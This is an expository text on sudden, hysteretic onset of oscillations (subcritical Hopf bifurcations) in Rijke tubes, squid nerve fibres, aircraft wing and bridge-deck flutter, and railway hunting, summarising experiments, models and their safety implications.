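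Coarse steps can't explain the gradual onset in the 2017 tube, though, because its tone began at a few pascals, while the tone in the 2014 tube started with a definite jump at every airflow. The two tubes do seem to have behaved differently. A blower sucked air out of one, and a compressor pushed air into the other. Their onset powers also differed widely: 337 W at the highest airflow in the 2014 tube and 614 W at a slightly lower airflow in the 2017 tube. Etikyala and Sujith do not explain the discrepancy.

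In another series, Gopalakrishnan and Sujith kept the power at 423 W and the airflow constant, and moved the mesh. As they moved it away from the inlet, the tone started at 19 cm and stopped at 36 cm. On the way back, it started only at 29 cm and stopped at 18 cm. The hysteresis was 1 cm wide at the end of the sounding range near the inlet and 7 cm wide at the far end. Someone who tested only the end near the inlet, in steps of a centimetre or more, could have missed the hysteresis.

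One explanation for sudden onset comes from the usual mathematical model of the tube, which Balasubramanian and Sujith proposed. In this model, the wire's heat loss rises with the square root of the air speed. The curve is steepest at low speeds, so a tone loud enough to nearly stop the air at the wire once per cycle has a disproportionate effect on the heat loss. According to the formula, the driving relative to the tone's amplitude is about 20% stronger when the air just stops once per cycle than when the tone is faint. The driving therefore grows faster than the damping as the tone gets louder, which makes the onset subcritical.

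If the tone is twice as loud as that, the air flows backwards past the wire for part of each cycle. This backward flow also cools the wire, so the extra heat enters the air at the wrong moment. The relative driving falls to about half its value for a faint tone, but the tone stops growing well before that.

Gopalakrishnan and Sujith report that Subramanian and colleagues found subcritical onset in this model whichever parameter they varied. The model therefore fits the 2014 tube but not the gradual onset at 60 litres in the 2017 tube. Something the formula leaves out must cause the gradual onset, but the experiments do not show what.

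### What a small rig can predict about an engine

Engineers study the tube because the same feedback between heat and sound occurs in rocket engines and gas turbines, with a flame in place of the mesh. In the 1960s, NASA engineers found violent pressure oscillations when they tested the Saturn V rocket's F1 engine. Modern gas turbines that mix fuel and air before burning them, to reduce emissions, have the same problem. *That Elusive Hum* (Lieuwen and McManus, 2002) shows a turbine part damaged by such oscillations.

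The type of onset determines whether an engine's operator can stop the oscillation by reversing the last adjustment, but airflow does not reliably predict the type. In the 2017 tube, onset was sudden at high flow rates and gradual at low ones. According to Etikyala and Sujith, Lieuwen (2002) found the opposite in *Experimental Investigation of Limit-Cycle Oscillations in an Unstable Gas Turbine Combustor*, with supercritical onset when the gas entered the combustor fast and subcritical onset when it entered slowly. They also cite calculations by Illingworth and colleagues in which the type of onset for a flame in a duct changed with the Peclet number. This number compares how fast the flow carries the fuel with how fast the fuel diffuses.

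The heat source probably causes these differences. A wire responds to sound by cooling faster or more slowly, whereas a flame changes its shape and sometimes its mixture of fuel and air. Both can satisfy Rayleigh's criterion for faint tones but respond quite differently to loud ones.

We can therefore predict rather little about an engine's type of onset from a small rig. At 60 litres a minute, even two electrically heated tubes from one laboratory had different types of onset. The tube shows that both types can occur in one machine and that a test at one flow rate does not establish the type at another. Engineers who need to know the type would have to test the engine itself across its operating range.

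### Noise that hides the hysteresis

Such a test is also difficult because an engine is much noisier than a laboratory tube. Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2013), in *Influence of system parameters and external noise on hysteresis characteristics*, used a loudspeaker to add random noise to their tube. They first measured the strength of the noise with the mesh placed where the tube could not sound by itself. With 20 pascals of noise, the curves for rising and falling power appeared to merge. The tone began at a lower power than without noise and was weaker, but it still started with a jump.

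Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2015) found in *Effect of external noise on the hysteresis characteristics of a thermoacoustic system* that the hysteresis narrowed as the noise increased, at the same rate for every airflow. Above a threshold noise level, they could no longer make out the subcritical transition, and the onset looked continuous, without a jump.

Noise narrows the hysteresis because it can push the tube across the border between the two basins of attraction. It can start the tone before the Hopf point when the power is rising and stop it before the fold point when the power is falling, so the two switching points move towards each other. Waiting longer at each power gives the noise more time to cause a switch, which makes the measured hysteresis narrower. If the noise is strong enough, the tube can switch back and forth many times during one measurement, and its typical amplitude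 then changes smoothly with the power.

Gopalakrishnan, Tony and colleagues measured how often each amplitude occurred in *Stochastic bifurcations in a prototypical thermoacoustic system* (2016). They set the power within the bistable range, recorded the sound for 120 seconds and, halfway through, used the loudspeaker to push the silent tube for 10 seconds at the frequency of its own tone. The background noise was about 2% of the tone's amplitude. The distribution of amplitudes had two separate peaks, one for the silent state and one for the tone that continued after the push. When they added noise half as strong as the tone, the distribution had only one peak, whether the power was below, within or above the bistable range. Their model also has a noise intensity above which two peaks never occur.

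Other kinds of noise may act differently. *Effects of background noises on nonlinear dynamics of a modelled thermoacoustic combustor* reports that, in its model, noise in the pressure, in the flow and from the combustion each affected the width of the hysteresis and the stability boundary differently. Vishnu, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Interplay between random fluctuations and rate dependent phenomena at slow passage*, add that noise makes it hard to identify the stable range from a map calculated without noise.

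A smooth curve measured in a noisy system is therefore weak evidence of a supercritical bifurcation. The loudspeaker did not change how the mesh heats the air, and the hysteresis would presumably return if the noise stopped. But while the noise lasts, the change is reversible in practice, because the tube does not stay in either state long enough for its earlier settings to matter.

### A tone started by a sudden rise in power

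The long waits in these experiments were meant to let the temperature settle and to avoid starting the tone early. Matveev had already found that a rapid increase in power can cause an early start. Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026) studied this effect in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, again at 100 litres a minute. They set the heater power through the voltage.

They first located the two switching points in ten slow runs, waiting 240 seconds at each voltage. The tone started at 2.26 ± 0.04 V and stopped at 2.08 ± 0.04 V. For the main experiment, they chose 2.16 V, between the two. When they raised the voltage to this value at 3 millivolts per second, the tube stayed silent in all ten trials. In another ten trials, they began with the same slow rise but then raised the voltage from 0.50 to 2.16 V within 0.3 milliseconds. The tube started to sound every time, with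 pressure fluctuations of 300 pascals, compared with 4 when it was silent, and it was still sounding when the run ended about 700 seconds later.

The voltage never reached the Hopf point, so the jump must have moved the tube into the basin of attraction of the tone. Noise is an unlikely cause, because in the stepwise runs the tube had stayed silent for 240 seconds at a time at voltages above 2.16 V. Sreelatha and colleagues call the effect shock-induced tipping and say their experiment is the first to demonstrate it in a real system.

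It is less clear how the jump carried the tube across the border, but the researchers suggest that the temperature of the mesh was decisive. Thermocouples react too slowly to follow this temperature, so they calculated it with a model that includes the heating and cooling of the mesh. In the model, the tone started whenever the mesh became hotter than 1.29 times the absolute temperature of the surrounding air. The closer the final power was to the Hopf point, the smaller the jump needed to start the tone.

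The model doesn't closely match the experiment, though. In the run that Sreelatha and colleagues compare with their measurements, the final power was only 0.5% below the Hopf point, while in the experiment it was about 9% below, if the resistance of the mesh was constant. A simple heat balance also gives the same final temperature whether the power rises slowly or at once, as long as the tube stays silent, so a high temperature alone can't explain why only the sudden rise started the tone. The speed of the heating may have mattered more, because air that warms abruptly also expands abruptly and could disturb the air in the tube, much as the loudspeaker did in the noise experiments.

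Whatever the mechanism, a power limit that protects a tube of this kind from sudden changes has to lie below the fold point, not just below the Hopf point. In this tube, the fold point was at a power about 15% below the Hopf point, compared with 6.7% in the 2017 tube at the same airflow. One likely reason is that this tube had weaker damping, with a decay rate of 11.9 per second compared with 18.5 in the 2017 tube. A limit 7% below the Hopf point would have been just low enough for the 2017 tube, but it would have allowed the jump to 2.16 V in this one.

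## A nerve fibre whose firing one pulse can stop

The squid giant axon is a nerve fibre thick enough to thread a wire along its inside. Over a range of steady currents, it can either fire repeatedly or stay silent, and one brief pulse can stop the firing while the current stays on.

### Why a steady current makes the axon fire

The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike, the signal that travels along the fibre, this voltage climbs to about +30 millivolts and falls back, according to Rivera-Sierra, Bisquert and Fenollosa (2026), in *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications*. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents behind the spike in squid axons and published a model of them in 1952. If V is the voltage in millivolts above rest, t the time in milliseconds and I the applied current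 in microamperes per square centimetre of membrane (µA/cm²), its main equation is

```
dV/dt = I − 120 m³h (V − 115) − 36 n⁴ (V + 12) − 0.3 (V − 10.6)
```

The term with 115 is the sodium current, which drives V up towards 115. The term with n is the potassium current, which pulls V down towards −12, and the last term is a small leak. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the sodium and potassium channels are open. As V rises, m and n rise and h falls, but m reacts about ten times faster than h and n.

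That difference in speed produces the spike. When V rises far enough, the sodium channels open, sodium flows in, and V rises further. A few milliseconds later, h has fallen and n has risen, so the sodium current stops and the potassium current brings V back down.

Under a weak steady current, the axon rests at a slightly higher voltage, where the outflow of potassium balances the current. Borisyuk and Rinzel (2005) explain in *Understanding Neuronal Dynamics by Geometrical Dissection of Minimal Models* that the model has exactly one equilibrium for every current, because the total steady ionic current always increases with the voltage.

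Under a stronger current, the dip in V below rest after each spike makes the next spike possible. The dip closes the potassium channels and makes the sodium channels available again, and the current then pushes V back up before the potassium channels have reopened far enough to hold it down. *Persistent Interruption in Parvalbumin-Positive Inhibitory Interneurons* (Upchurch, Knowlton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same condition for a whole class of neurons, whose spikes must follow each other quickly enough that the slow outward currents never reach equilibrium. Such neurons can't fire arbitrarily slowly. The Hodgkin–Huxley model starts firing at 52 spikes a second, according to *Ion Channel Density Regulates Switches between Regular and Fast Spiking in Soma*.

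### Two Hopf points of different types

As the current rises in the standard model, the equilibrium loses stability at about 9.8 µA/cm² and regains it at about 154.5 µA/cm². The lower Hopf point is subcritical and the upper one is supercritical.

The fold point of the full-sized spikes is at about 6.2 µA/cm², below the lower Hopf point. Rowat and Greenwood (2014), in *The ISI distribution of the stochastic Hodgkin-Huxley neuron*, therefore put the bistable range at about 6.2 to 9.8 µA/cm². The width of this range is 37% of the onset current, compared with 6.7% of the onset power in the 2017 Rijke tube.

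| Steady current (µA/cm²) | Stable behaviour of the model |
|---|---|
| below 6.2 | rest |
| 6.2 to 9.8 | rest or repeated firing |
| 9.8 to 154.5 | repeated firing |
| above 154.5 | steady raised voltage |

The spikes shrink as the current rises, and just below 154.5 µA/cm² only a small ripple remains. Lowering the current from above that value would make the ripple appear and grow smoothly.

These figures apply at 6.3 °C, the model's reference temperature. The channels react three times as fast for every ten degrees of warming, so at 28.85 °C they react about 12 times as fast as at 6.3 °C. The potassium current then no longer lags far enough behind the voltage to make the equilibrium unstable. In Borisyuk and Rinzel's calculations, the two Hopf points meet and disappear at this temperature, and in a warmer axon the equilibrium is stable at every current.

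A step of current to a value between the fold point and the Hopf point can start the firing if the axon's state at that moment lies in the firing's basin of attraction, as with a step of heater power in the Rijke tube.

### A pulse that ends the firing

Under normal conditions, a squid axon instead fires once and then stays silent, however strong or long the current is. *Optimal Stimulus Shapes for Neuronal Excitation* attributes this difference between the axon and the model to a single parameter in the model's equation for n.

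Experimenters can make an axon fire repeatedly by lowering the calcium in the bath, which makes the membrane easier to excite. *Oscillation and Repetitive Firing in Squid Axons* (Guttman, 1970) reports that real axons under a constant current sometimes mixed spikes with much smaller oscillations, which the model did not predict.

Guttman, Lewis and Rinzel (1980), in *Control of repetitive firing in squid axon membrane as a model*, used axons in a low-calcium bath and kept the voltage equal along the segment. They applied a step of current just above the threshold for repeated firing, then added a brief pulse. A pulse of the right size, at the right moment in the cycle, stopped the firing even though the step of current continued. The voltage and the ionic currents then oscillated less and less as they settled towards a steady state.

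Pulses in either direction could stop the firing. A pulse that raises the voltage acts in the same direction as the current that sustains the firing, so a loss of drive can't explain why the firing stopped. The decaying swings are expected near a stable equilibrium with complex eigenvalues. According to Borisyuk and Rinzel, the axon also showed hysteresis when the current rose and fell slowly.

After other pulses, the firing resumed at its old frequency, but every later spike came earlier or later than it would have without the pulse.

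### Why size and timing both matter

A pulse changes the voltage almost at once, while h and n stay nearly constant. It therefore shifts the state only along the voltage axis, and at most moments in the cycle the resting state's basin may not lie in that direction.

The amplitude equation with a = 1 shows how a pulse can stop the firing. Let x = r cos θ stand for the voltage and y = r sin θ for the slow variables, so that a pulse changes only x. At μ = −0.1, the stable cycle has an amplitude of 0.942, and every state within 0.336 of the equilibrium settles to rest.

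At θ = 0, the state is at x = 0.942 and y = 0. To stop the oscillation, a pulse must lower x by 0.61 to 1.28. After a smaller pulse, the oscillation grows back with its timing unchanged. A pulse of 1.5 takes the state past the far side of the basin, to x = −0.558, and the oscillation resumes half a cycle ahead.

At θ = 90°, no pulse of any size can stop the oscillation, because the pulse leaves y at 0.942. A pulse that lowers x by 0.5 moves the phase to 118°. The amplitude then returns to 0.942, and the rhythm continues at its old frequency, which the limit cycle determines. Nothing restores the old timing, so the rhythm stays 28°, or about 8% of a cycle, ahead. This corresponds to the shifted firing in the axon.

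A pulse along x can end this oscillation only if it comes within about 21° of θ = 0 or θ = 180°. These two ranges make up 23% of the cycle. The share rises to 42% at μ = −0.2, nearer the fold point, and falls to 15% at μ = −0.05, nearer the Hopf point. Borisyuk and Rinzel expect the same tendency in the nerve model, where firing should be easiest to stop just above the fold point and easiest to start close to the Hopf point.

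In the nerve model, a pulse is most likely to stop the firing when the cycle passes close to the equilibrium. A pulse that lowers the voltage should come just before the upstroke of a spike, and one that raises it should come at the end of the recovery. Borisyuk and Rinzel simulated this at 9 µA/cm², with one-millisecond pulses of 5 and 10 µA/cm². Given the membrane's capacitance, a pulse of 5 µA/cm² shifts the voltage by only about 5 millivolts, whereas a spike is about 100 millivolts high.

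The border between the basins is harder to picture in the nerve model than in the amplitude equation, because the model has four state variables and a closed curve can't divide a four-dimensional space into two parts. *A Codimension-2 Bifurcation Controlling Endogenous Bursting Activity and Pulse-Triggered Responses* describes the border as the stable manifold of an unstable orbit, which is the set of states from which the system would approach that orbit. The border can have a complicated shape, so a diagram of the voltage and one slow variable is only a rough guide to which pulses will stop the firing.

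### Two ways back to rest

An experimenter can therefore stop the firing in two ways. One is to lower the steady current below the fold point, about 6.2 µA/cm² in the standard model, and wait for the firing to die out. The other is a state reset, in which the steady current stays the same and a pulse moves the fibre back into the basin of attraction of its resting state.

The experimenter can stop the firing by lowering the current below the fold point, without knowing where the axon is in its cycle, because every starting state there leads to rest. The experimenter can then slowly raise the current to its old value, say 8 µA/cm², and the axon will stay silent, in the same resting state that a successful pulse would have produced. The method fails if the current can't be lowered that far, or if it has to stay on for some other reason.

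A state reset avoids that problem, but it lasts only if the old equilibrium is still stable. At 12 µA/cm², above the Hopf point, a pulse could bring the model close to its equilibrium and stop the firing briefly, but the oscillation would grow back. Even within the bistable range, a large enough disturbance can restart the firing.

Precise timing is unnecessary if the reset controls more of the state. Paydarfar, Forger and Clay (2001), in *Control of transitions between repetitive firing and quiescence by stochastic stimulation*, stopped squid axons from firing with a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that supplies whatever current will hold the voltage at a chosen value. They briefly held the voltage near its equilibrium value, and the axons stayed silent after the release. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, m, h and n respond only to the voltage, so during the clamp they settle to their equilibrium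 values, with time constants of less than 10 milliseconds. The whole state then lies close to the equilibrium, regardless of the phase at which the clamp began.

Some systems start firing only if pushed. *A model of on/off transitions in neurons of the deep cerebellar nuclei* describes a neuron model in which, at low external calcium, rest and firing coexist at currents between 0 and 4 µA/cm². The cycles form a closed loop with a fold at each end and no Hopf point, so rest stays stable across the whole range and a slow rise in current never starts firing. Two subcritical Hopf points appear only when the calcium concentration exceeds about 1.26 millimoles per litre.

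### Noise that stops and starts the firing

Random currents can have the same effect as a well-timed pulse, because a fluctuation of suitable size eventually arrives at a suitable moment. Paydarfar and colleagues tested this on seven bistable axons. They had made the axons fire without any steady current, using an alkaline solution inside the axon rather than low calcium outside, and had confirmed that a single brief pulse could start the firing from rest.

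They then applied noise, a randomly varying current with an average of zero, for 1 to 10 seconds. Weak noise quickly stopped the firing and left only small oscillations around the equilibrium. Under slightly stronger noise, single spikes or bursts alternated with silence, and under still stronger noise the silent periods became shorter. All seven axons behaved this way. Because the noise also started the firing again, exhaustion can't explain the silences.

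Weak noise stopped the firing far more often than it started it, probably because a firing axon passes near the border between the basins once in every cycle, while a silent one stays at some distance from it. Uzuntarla, Cressman and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse stochastic resonance induced by ion channel noise*, cite simulations by Tuckwell and co-workers that showed the same pattern. As the noise increased, the average firing rate first fell to a minimum and then rose. They also summarise the later squid experiments that Paydarfar, Forger and Clay (2006) reported in *Noisy inputs and the induction of on-off switching behavior*. In those experiments, the timing of the switches depended on both the strength of the noise and its frequencies.

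Alternation between firing and silence does not prove that a neuron is bistable. The channels in a real membrane open and close at random, which creates noise. When Rowat and Greenwood include this noise in the model, the switching continues at currents well below and above the bistable range of the noise-free model.

*Dynamics of On-Off Neural Firing Patterns and Stochastic Effects* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) examined alternation between rest and bursts of firing in injured rat nerves, rat hippocampal neurons and rabbit pressure sensors. As the researchers changed the potassium concentration, the pressure or the current, rest gave way to this alternation and then to continuous firing. The bursts grew longer along the way, and their timing appeared random. These results fit noise near a subcritical Hopf point, but they are less direct evidence for two stable states than the squid axon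 experiments, in which single pulses and clamps switched the firing on and off.

### An interruption that wears off

Upchurch and colleagues studied a related effect in fast-firing interneurons of the mouse hippocampus, cells that inhibit their neighbours. Earlier experiments by Chamberland and co-workers had shown that a brief inhibitory signal could silence such a cell for hundreds of milliseconds after the signal ended. This silence tripled the firing rate of the excitatory cells that the interneurons normally inhibit. Blocking a potassium channel called Kv1 prevented the silence.

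Upchurch and colleagues examined 35 interneurons, and 34 had a clear minimum firing rate, as the squid model does. They then built a model in which a current of 450 picoamperes produced steady firing. To imitate the inhibitory signal, they cut the current to 350 picoamperes and returned it to 450 over 200 milliseconds. The model neuron stayed silent for hundreds of milliseconds more, then began to fire again by itself.

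The delay comes from the Kv1 potassium channel, which slowly becomes unavailable while the voltage stays raised and recovers during the dip after each spike. In the firing neuron, the available fraction therefore builds up to a level at which rest is stable as well as firing. The inhibitory signal moves the neuron into the basin of attraction of rest. During the silence, the available fraction falls, which weakens the potassium current that keeps the neuron quiet, until the model crosses a subcritical Hopf point and spirals out into firing. The applied current is back at its earlier value throughout the silence, but the slow change in Kv1 acts like a control parameter.

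This slow change also makes the silence more reliable. The researchers compared their model with one that lacks Kv1 and describes interneurons in another brain region, the entorhinal cortex. Inhibition could interrupt firing in that model too, because it is bistable near its own subcritical Hopf point, but the interruption did not withstand noise. With Kv1, the silence begins further from the Hopf point, where the basin of rest is wider, so a random fluctuation is less likely to restart the firing.

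## Flutter in aircraft wings and bridge decks

A gust can start a wing or bridge oscillating at a wind speed where the structure had seemed stable. For these structures, this is a more pressing problem than the opposite change, from oscillation to rest, which a brief pulse can cause in a squid axon.

Flutter is an oscillation that takes its energy from a steady wind. The structure's movement changes the air forces on it, and above a critical wind speed these changes add more energy in each cycle than damping removes. Heremans, Dimitriadis and Denoël (2024) rank flutter analysis among the most important tasks in designing a wing or a bridge deck, because flutter can destroy either.

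### How the wind drives a wing

A wing can move up and down (heave) and twist nose-up and nose-down (pitch). Pitching the nose up increases the lift. If the nose is up while the wing rises and down while it falls, the change in lift always acts in the direction of motion and adds energy. If the nose is highest when the wing is highest, the change in lift helps the motion for half of the cycle and opposes it equally for the other half, so it adds no net energy.

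The pitching therefore has to run ahead of the heaving, ideally by a quarter of a cycle, and it can only stay ahead if both motions have the same frequency. In still air the two frequencies usually differ. *Modelling of physical systems with a Hopf bifurcation* (Lee, Barton and Renson, 2022) gives the masses and spring stiffnesses of a model wing. These imply that the wing heaves about 2.3 times a second and pitches about 2.8 times a second when each motion occurs alone. Wind can close such a gap. In tests on thin plates described in *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013), a faster wind raised the frequency of the vertical motion and lowered that of the twisting, and flutter began at the speed where the two frequencies met.

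### The linear flutter speed and the fold speed

The linear flutter speed is the wind speed at the Hopf point. To find it, engineers raise the wind speed in their equations step by step until an eigenvalue has a positive real part, as *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks* (2022) explains for bridges. Because the calculation is linear, it can't show whether flutter starts gradually or suddenly.

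If the onset is subcritical, the fold point lies at a lower wind speed than the onset. Below this fold speed, flutter dies out however hard a gust strikes the wing, unless the system has a separate branch of oscillations.

In *Data-driven Bayesian inference for stochastic model identification of nonlinear aeroelastic systems*, McGurk, Lye and colleagues compute a linear flutter speed of 17.8 metres per second and a fold speed of 13.7 metres per second for a model wing. They take the lower speed as the limit of safe operation. Air forces grow with the square of the wind speed, so at this limit they are only about 59% of what they are at the linear flutter speed.

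McGurk and colleagues add that designers often neglect nonlinear effects because they take a lot of computation. Neglecting them is becoming riskier as wings get lighter and more flexible. A long, thin wing bends so far that its changed shape alters the forces on it, even if its material behaves linearly. Eaton, Howcroft and colleagues, in *Numerical Continuation of Limit Cycle Oscillations and Bifurcations in High-Aspect-Ratio Wings*, found that this geometric effect alone can produce subcritical flutter in their model.

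### A wing section in a wind tunnel

In *Experimental bifurcation analysis of a wing profile*, Tartaruga, Barton and colleagues (2019) measured both speeds on a real wing section in a low-turbulence wind tunnel at the University of Bristol. The wing was rigid, 60 cm long, and mounted on a shaft a quarter of the way back from its front edge. The shaft turned in bearings, which let the wing pitch, and the plates holding the bearings could slide up and down on vertical rods, which let it heave.

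Springs resisted both heaving and pitching. The researchers placed the wing's centre of gravity slightly off the axis of rotation, so that heaving would cause pitching and the wing would flutter at a moderate wind speed. They also used a pitch spring that stiffens at large angles, which limited the flutter to a size the rig could withstand, and added impact absorbers as a backup. A laser measured the heave and a rotary encoder measured the pitch, both 5,000 times a second.

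The team raised the wind speed in steps from about 14 metres per second and let small irregularities in the airflow disturb the wing. The wing stayed at rest until just above 24 metres per second, then began to oscillate with a heave of a few centimetres. When they lowered the wind speed, the flutter continued until it collapsed just above 16 metres per second. The bistable range was therefore about 8 metres per second wide, a third of the onset speed.

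A difference between the rising and falling sweeps does not prove that the Hopf bifurcation is subcritical. *The origin of hysteresis in the flag instability* (2011) offers another explanation for hysteresis in thin plates that flutter like flags. A slight curvature stiffens the plate and delays the onset, but once the plate flutters, the motion flattens it. The flutter then continues as the flow slows, down to the lower threshold that theory predicts for a flat plate. Deliberately adding curvature raised the onset speed but left the stopping speed and the amplitude unchanged, as this explanation requires. The explanation cannot account for all cases, since flags in a flowing soap film also showed bistability.

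In the flag explanation, the plate has effectively different properties when it starts to flutter than when it stops. A subcritical Hopf bifurcation can occur without such a change, but it requires an unstable limit cycle between rest and flutter. Tartaruga and colleagues therefore set out to measure that cycle directly.

### Holding the wing on the unstable cycle

Experimenters can't observe an unstable cycle in an ordinary test because the wing never stays on it. They can observe it with control-based continuation, in which a feedback controller holds the system near the cycle while they look for the cycle's exact size. Sieber, Gonzalez-Buelga and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental continuation of periodic orbits through a fold*, used this technique on a pendulum with a vertically shaken pivot. They started with stable rotations and followed them through a fold onto the unstable part of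 the branch.

At Bristol, an electric shaker pushed the wing up and down with the force

```
u = Kp e + Kd (de/dt)
```

Here e is the difference between the target heave and the actual heave, and Kp and Kd are constants that set how strongly the controller reacts. If the wing strays from the target motion, the force brings it back.

Almost any target would make the wing oscillate, but usually only because the shaker keeps pushing it. The researchers therefore tried a series of target amplitudes at each wind speed and recorded how far the wing's motion departed from the target. At one amplitude, the departure fell to a minimum close to zero, and so did the force. The wing was then moving almost as it would without the shaker, which only corrected small deviations caused by turbulence. That motion is a limit cycle of the uncontrolled wing, though the method finds it only approximately because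 the force cannot be exactly zero in a real airflow.

The shaking sets the rhythm of a pendulum with a shaken pivot, but a fluttering wing has its own period, which varies with turbulence. A target that depended only on time would soon be out of step with the wing, so the researchers made it depend on where the wing was in its cycle. *Reduced-order modelling of flutter oscillations using normal forms and scientific machine learning* (2020) tested a controller of this kind on a simulated wing. The unstable cycles found with the controller agreed well with those computed without it.

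Tartaruga and colleagues then held the wing on the unstable cycle at 17.5 metres per second and switched the controller off. The wing went to full flutter in roughly 70% of the trials and came to rest in the other 30%. They do not give the number of trials, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The important result is that both outcomes occurred, because a wing released well inside either basin of attraction would have gone the same way every time. The controller had evidently held the wing close to the border between the basins, where the turbulence at release decided the outcome.

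Lee and colleagues used the same technique on a wing section of this kind in the same tunnel. They measured stable cycles at 14.9, 15.6, 16.5 and 17.3 metres per second, and unstable cycles at the first three speeds. They then fitted the amplitude equation with linear, cubic and fifth-order terms, together with a neural network that converts its circular orbits into the wing's motion. The fit put the Hopf point at 17.67 metres per second and the fold at 14.66.

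Both figures are less certain than their decimal places imply. The fitted Hopf point lies above the highest speed at which the team used a measured cycle, and the fold moved noticeably when they left out one of the stable cycles. McGurk and colleagues analysed measurements from the rig with a statistical method that gives a range for each result. For one arrangement of the springs, the lower end of the 95% range for the fold was 14 metres per second with two sampling methods and 12.2 with a third, although they suspect that the third exaggerates the uncertainty. An engineer using the fold as a safety limit would need a margin below the best estimate.

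### Why a small test disturbance can miss the danger

In a simple flutter test, an engineer taps the wing at a fixed wind speed and checks that the vibration dies out. A small tap leaves the wing inside the unstable cycle, so the wing can pass the test at a speed where a strong enough gust would push it outside the cycle and start full flutter.

The values fitted by Lee and colleagues allow an estimate of how large the disturbance has to be. The bistable range is 17.67 − 14.66 = 3.01 metres per second wide, and in the amplitude equation this width equals a²/4, so a is about 3.47. The usual formula for the two cycles then gives the threshold as a share of the full flutter amplitude:

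| Wind speed (metres per second) | Disturbance needed, as a share of full flutter |
|---|---|
| 14.9 | 75% |
| 15.6 | 53% |
| 16.5 | 35% |
| 17.3 | 18% |
| above 17.67 | any, however small |

These shares are approximate because they leave out the neural network's correction. At 16.5 metres per second, if a tap moves the wing by a tenth of its flutter amplitude, the motion dies out every time the test is repeated. A gust four times as strong as the tap would start the flutter if it struck at a suitable moment, as with a pulse to a nerve.

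Continual turbulence can also blur the onset. Beregi, Barton and colleagues (2021), in *Using scientific machine learning for experimental bifurcation analysis of dynamic systems*, simulated a wing with a Hopf point at about 24 metres per second and added a random twisting force. With the stronger of two noise levels, the onset appeared at about 23 metres per second, close to the speed at which the noise alone shook the wing by more than the amplitude of the unstable cycle. A test in rough air could therefore underestimate the linear flutter speed, while a test in very smooth air would miss most of the bistable range.

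Engineers can look for the hysteresis range by starting the flutter themselves. *Experimental confirmation of LCO for active control of transonic flutter* reports such a test on a wing in air moving at close to the speed of sound, with the tunnel pressure as the control parameter. The experimenters used the wing's leading edge to shake it until it fluttered. The flutter continued after they stopped the shaking, and ended only when they had slowly lowered the pressure to a value they identified as the fold.

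This kind of test is risky because, as McGurk and colleagues point out, even a stable oscillation of limited size could damage a real structure. The oscillation stops when the wind speed drops below the fold speed, but any cracks it has caused in a wing remain.

### Railway vehicles that hunt

Rail vehicles have the same two critical speeds. Their wheels are slightly conical, and each pair is fixed to a common axle. When a pair shifts to the left, its left wheel rolls on a larger radius than its right wheel, which steers the pair back towards the middle. The pair overshoots and is then steered back from the other side. At low speed this weaving dies out, but above a critical speed it continues by itself and the vehicle sways from side to side, which railway engineers call hunting.

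Railway engineers call the Hopf point the linear critical speed. If the onset is subcritical, they call the fold the nonlinear critical speed. Between these two speeds, a large enough irregularity in the track can make a smoothly running vehicle start hunting.

Both speeds can change for a given vehicle. *Acceleration data-based robust on-board monitoring of hunting proximity in railway vehicles* (2026) attributes hunting to wheel-rail contact and the suspension, and describes the hunting speed as generally unknown because it changes with the condition of the vehicle and the track. The proposed monitoring system uses measured accelerations to estimate how close a vehicle is to hunting. It relies on an exponent that is negative while disturbances die out and should approach zero, or become slightly positive, as the vehicle nears the hunting speed.

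For a vehicle with subcritical onset, what such a warning means would depend on which hunting speed it refers to. Tiny disturbances of smooth running die out at any speed below the linear critical speed, so an exponent based on them would still be negative at speeds where a bad stretch of track could start the hunting. To warn of that danger, the system would also need the nonlinear critical speed, or at least the size of disturbance the vehicle can take without starting to hunt.

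### Soft and hard flutter of bridge decks

Bridge engineers distinguish soft flutter from hard flutter. In soft flutter, the deck starts to oscillate slightly at the critical wind speed, and the amplitude grows as the wind strengthens. In hard flutter, the deck reaches a large, possibly destructive amplitude almost as soon as the wind passes the critical speed. Soft and hard flutter correspond roughly to supercritical and subcritical onset, although a steep supercritical onset can look hard if there are few measurements near the critical speed.

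The shape of the deck affects how it flutters. According to *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks*, a streamlined deck usually flutters like a wing, by a combination of vertical movement and twisting. A deep or blunt deck can flutter by twisting alone. For the second case, the critical wind speed is the one at which

```
A₂* = 4 m ξ / (ρB⁴)
```

The left side, which engineers measure or compute for each deck shape, describes how strongly the wind drives a small twisting motion. On the right, m is the deck's resistance to rotation (its moment of inertia per metre of length), ξ is its structural damping, ρ is the density of the air and B is the width of the deck. The formula gives the point where the wind supplies as much energy as damping removes. Doubling the damping doubles the value that A₂* has to reach.

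The formula applies only to small motions, so it gives the Hopf point but not the type of bifurcation. As in the Rijke tube, the type depends on how the driving changes as the motion grows. The flutter is soft if the driving per degree of twist weakens and hard if it strengthens.

*Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* quotes an older definition of the flutter speed that shows this dependence on amplitude. In this definition, an outside force keeps the deck oscillating at a constant amplitude while the wind speed rises. The force needed first increases, then decreases, and the flutter speed is the wind speed at which the air alone sustains the motion. For a tiny amplitude, this is the linear flutter speed. For a larger amplitude, it is higher if the flutter is soft and lower if it is hard. The Bristol experiments applied the same principle, but fixed the wind speed and searched for the amplitude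 at which no outside force was needed.

*Nonlinear dynamic interactions between flow-induced galloping and shell-like buckling* (2014) works through a related case of sudden onset. Galloping is an oscillation of a blunt body across the wind that, unlike classical flutter, needs no twisting. In the model, the damping force is r times the body's velocity x′, and the wind force is ½pv²C(x′/v), where v is the wind speed, p a constant and C a curve fitted to wind-tunnel measurements by Novak. For small motions the slope of the curve is 1.067, so the wind force is ½ × 1.067 × pv times the velocity. It equals the damping force at

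```
v = 2r / (1.067 p)
```

With r = p = 0.1 in the model's units, the Hopf point is at v = 1.875. The branch of computed cycles starts there unstable, extends to lower wind speeds and becomes stable at a fold. The effective slope of the wind force must therefore increase with amplitude at first, which corresponds to hard flutter in a bridge.

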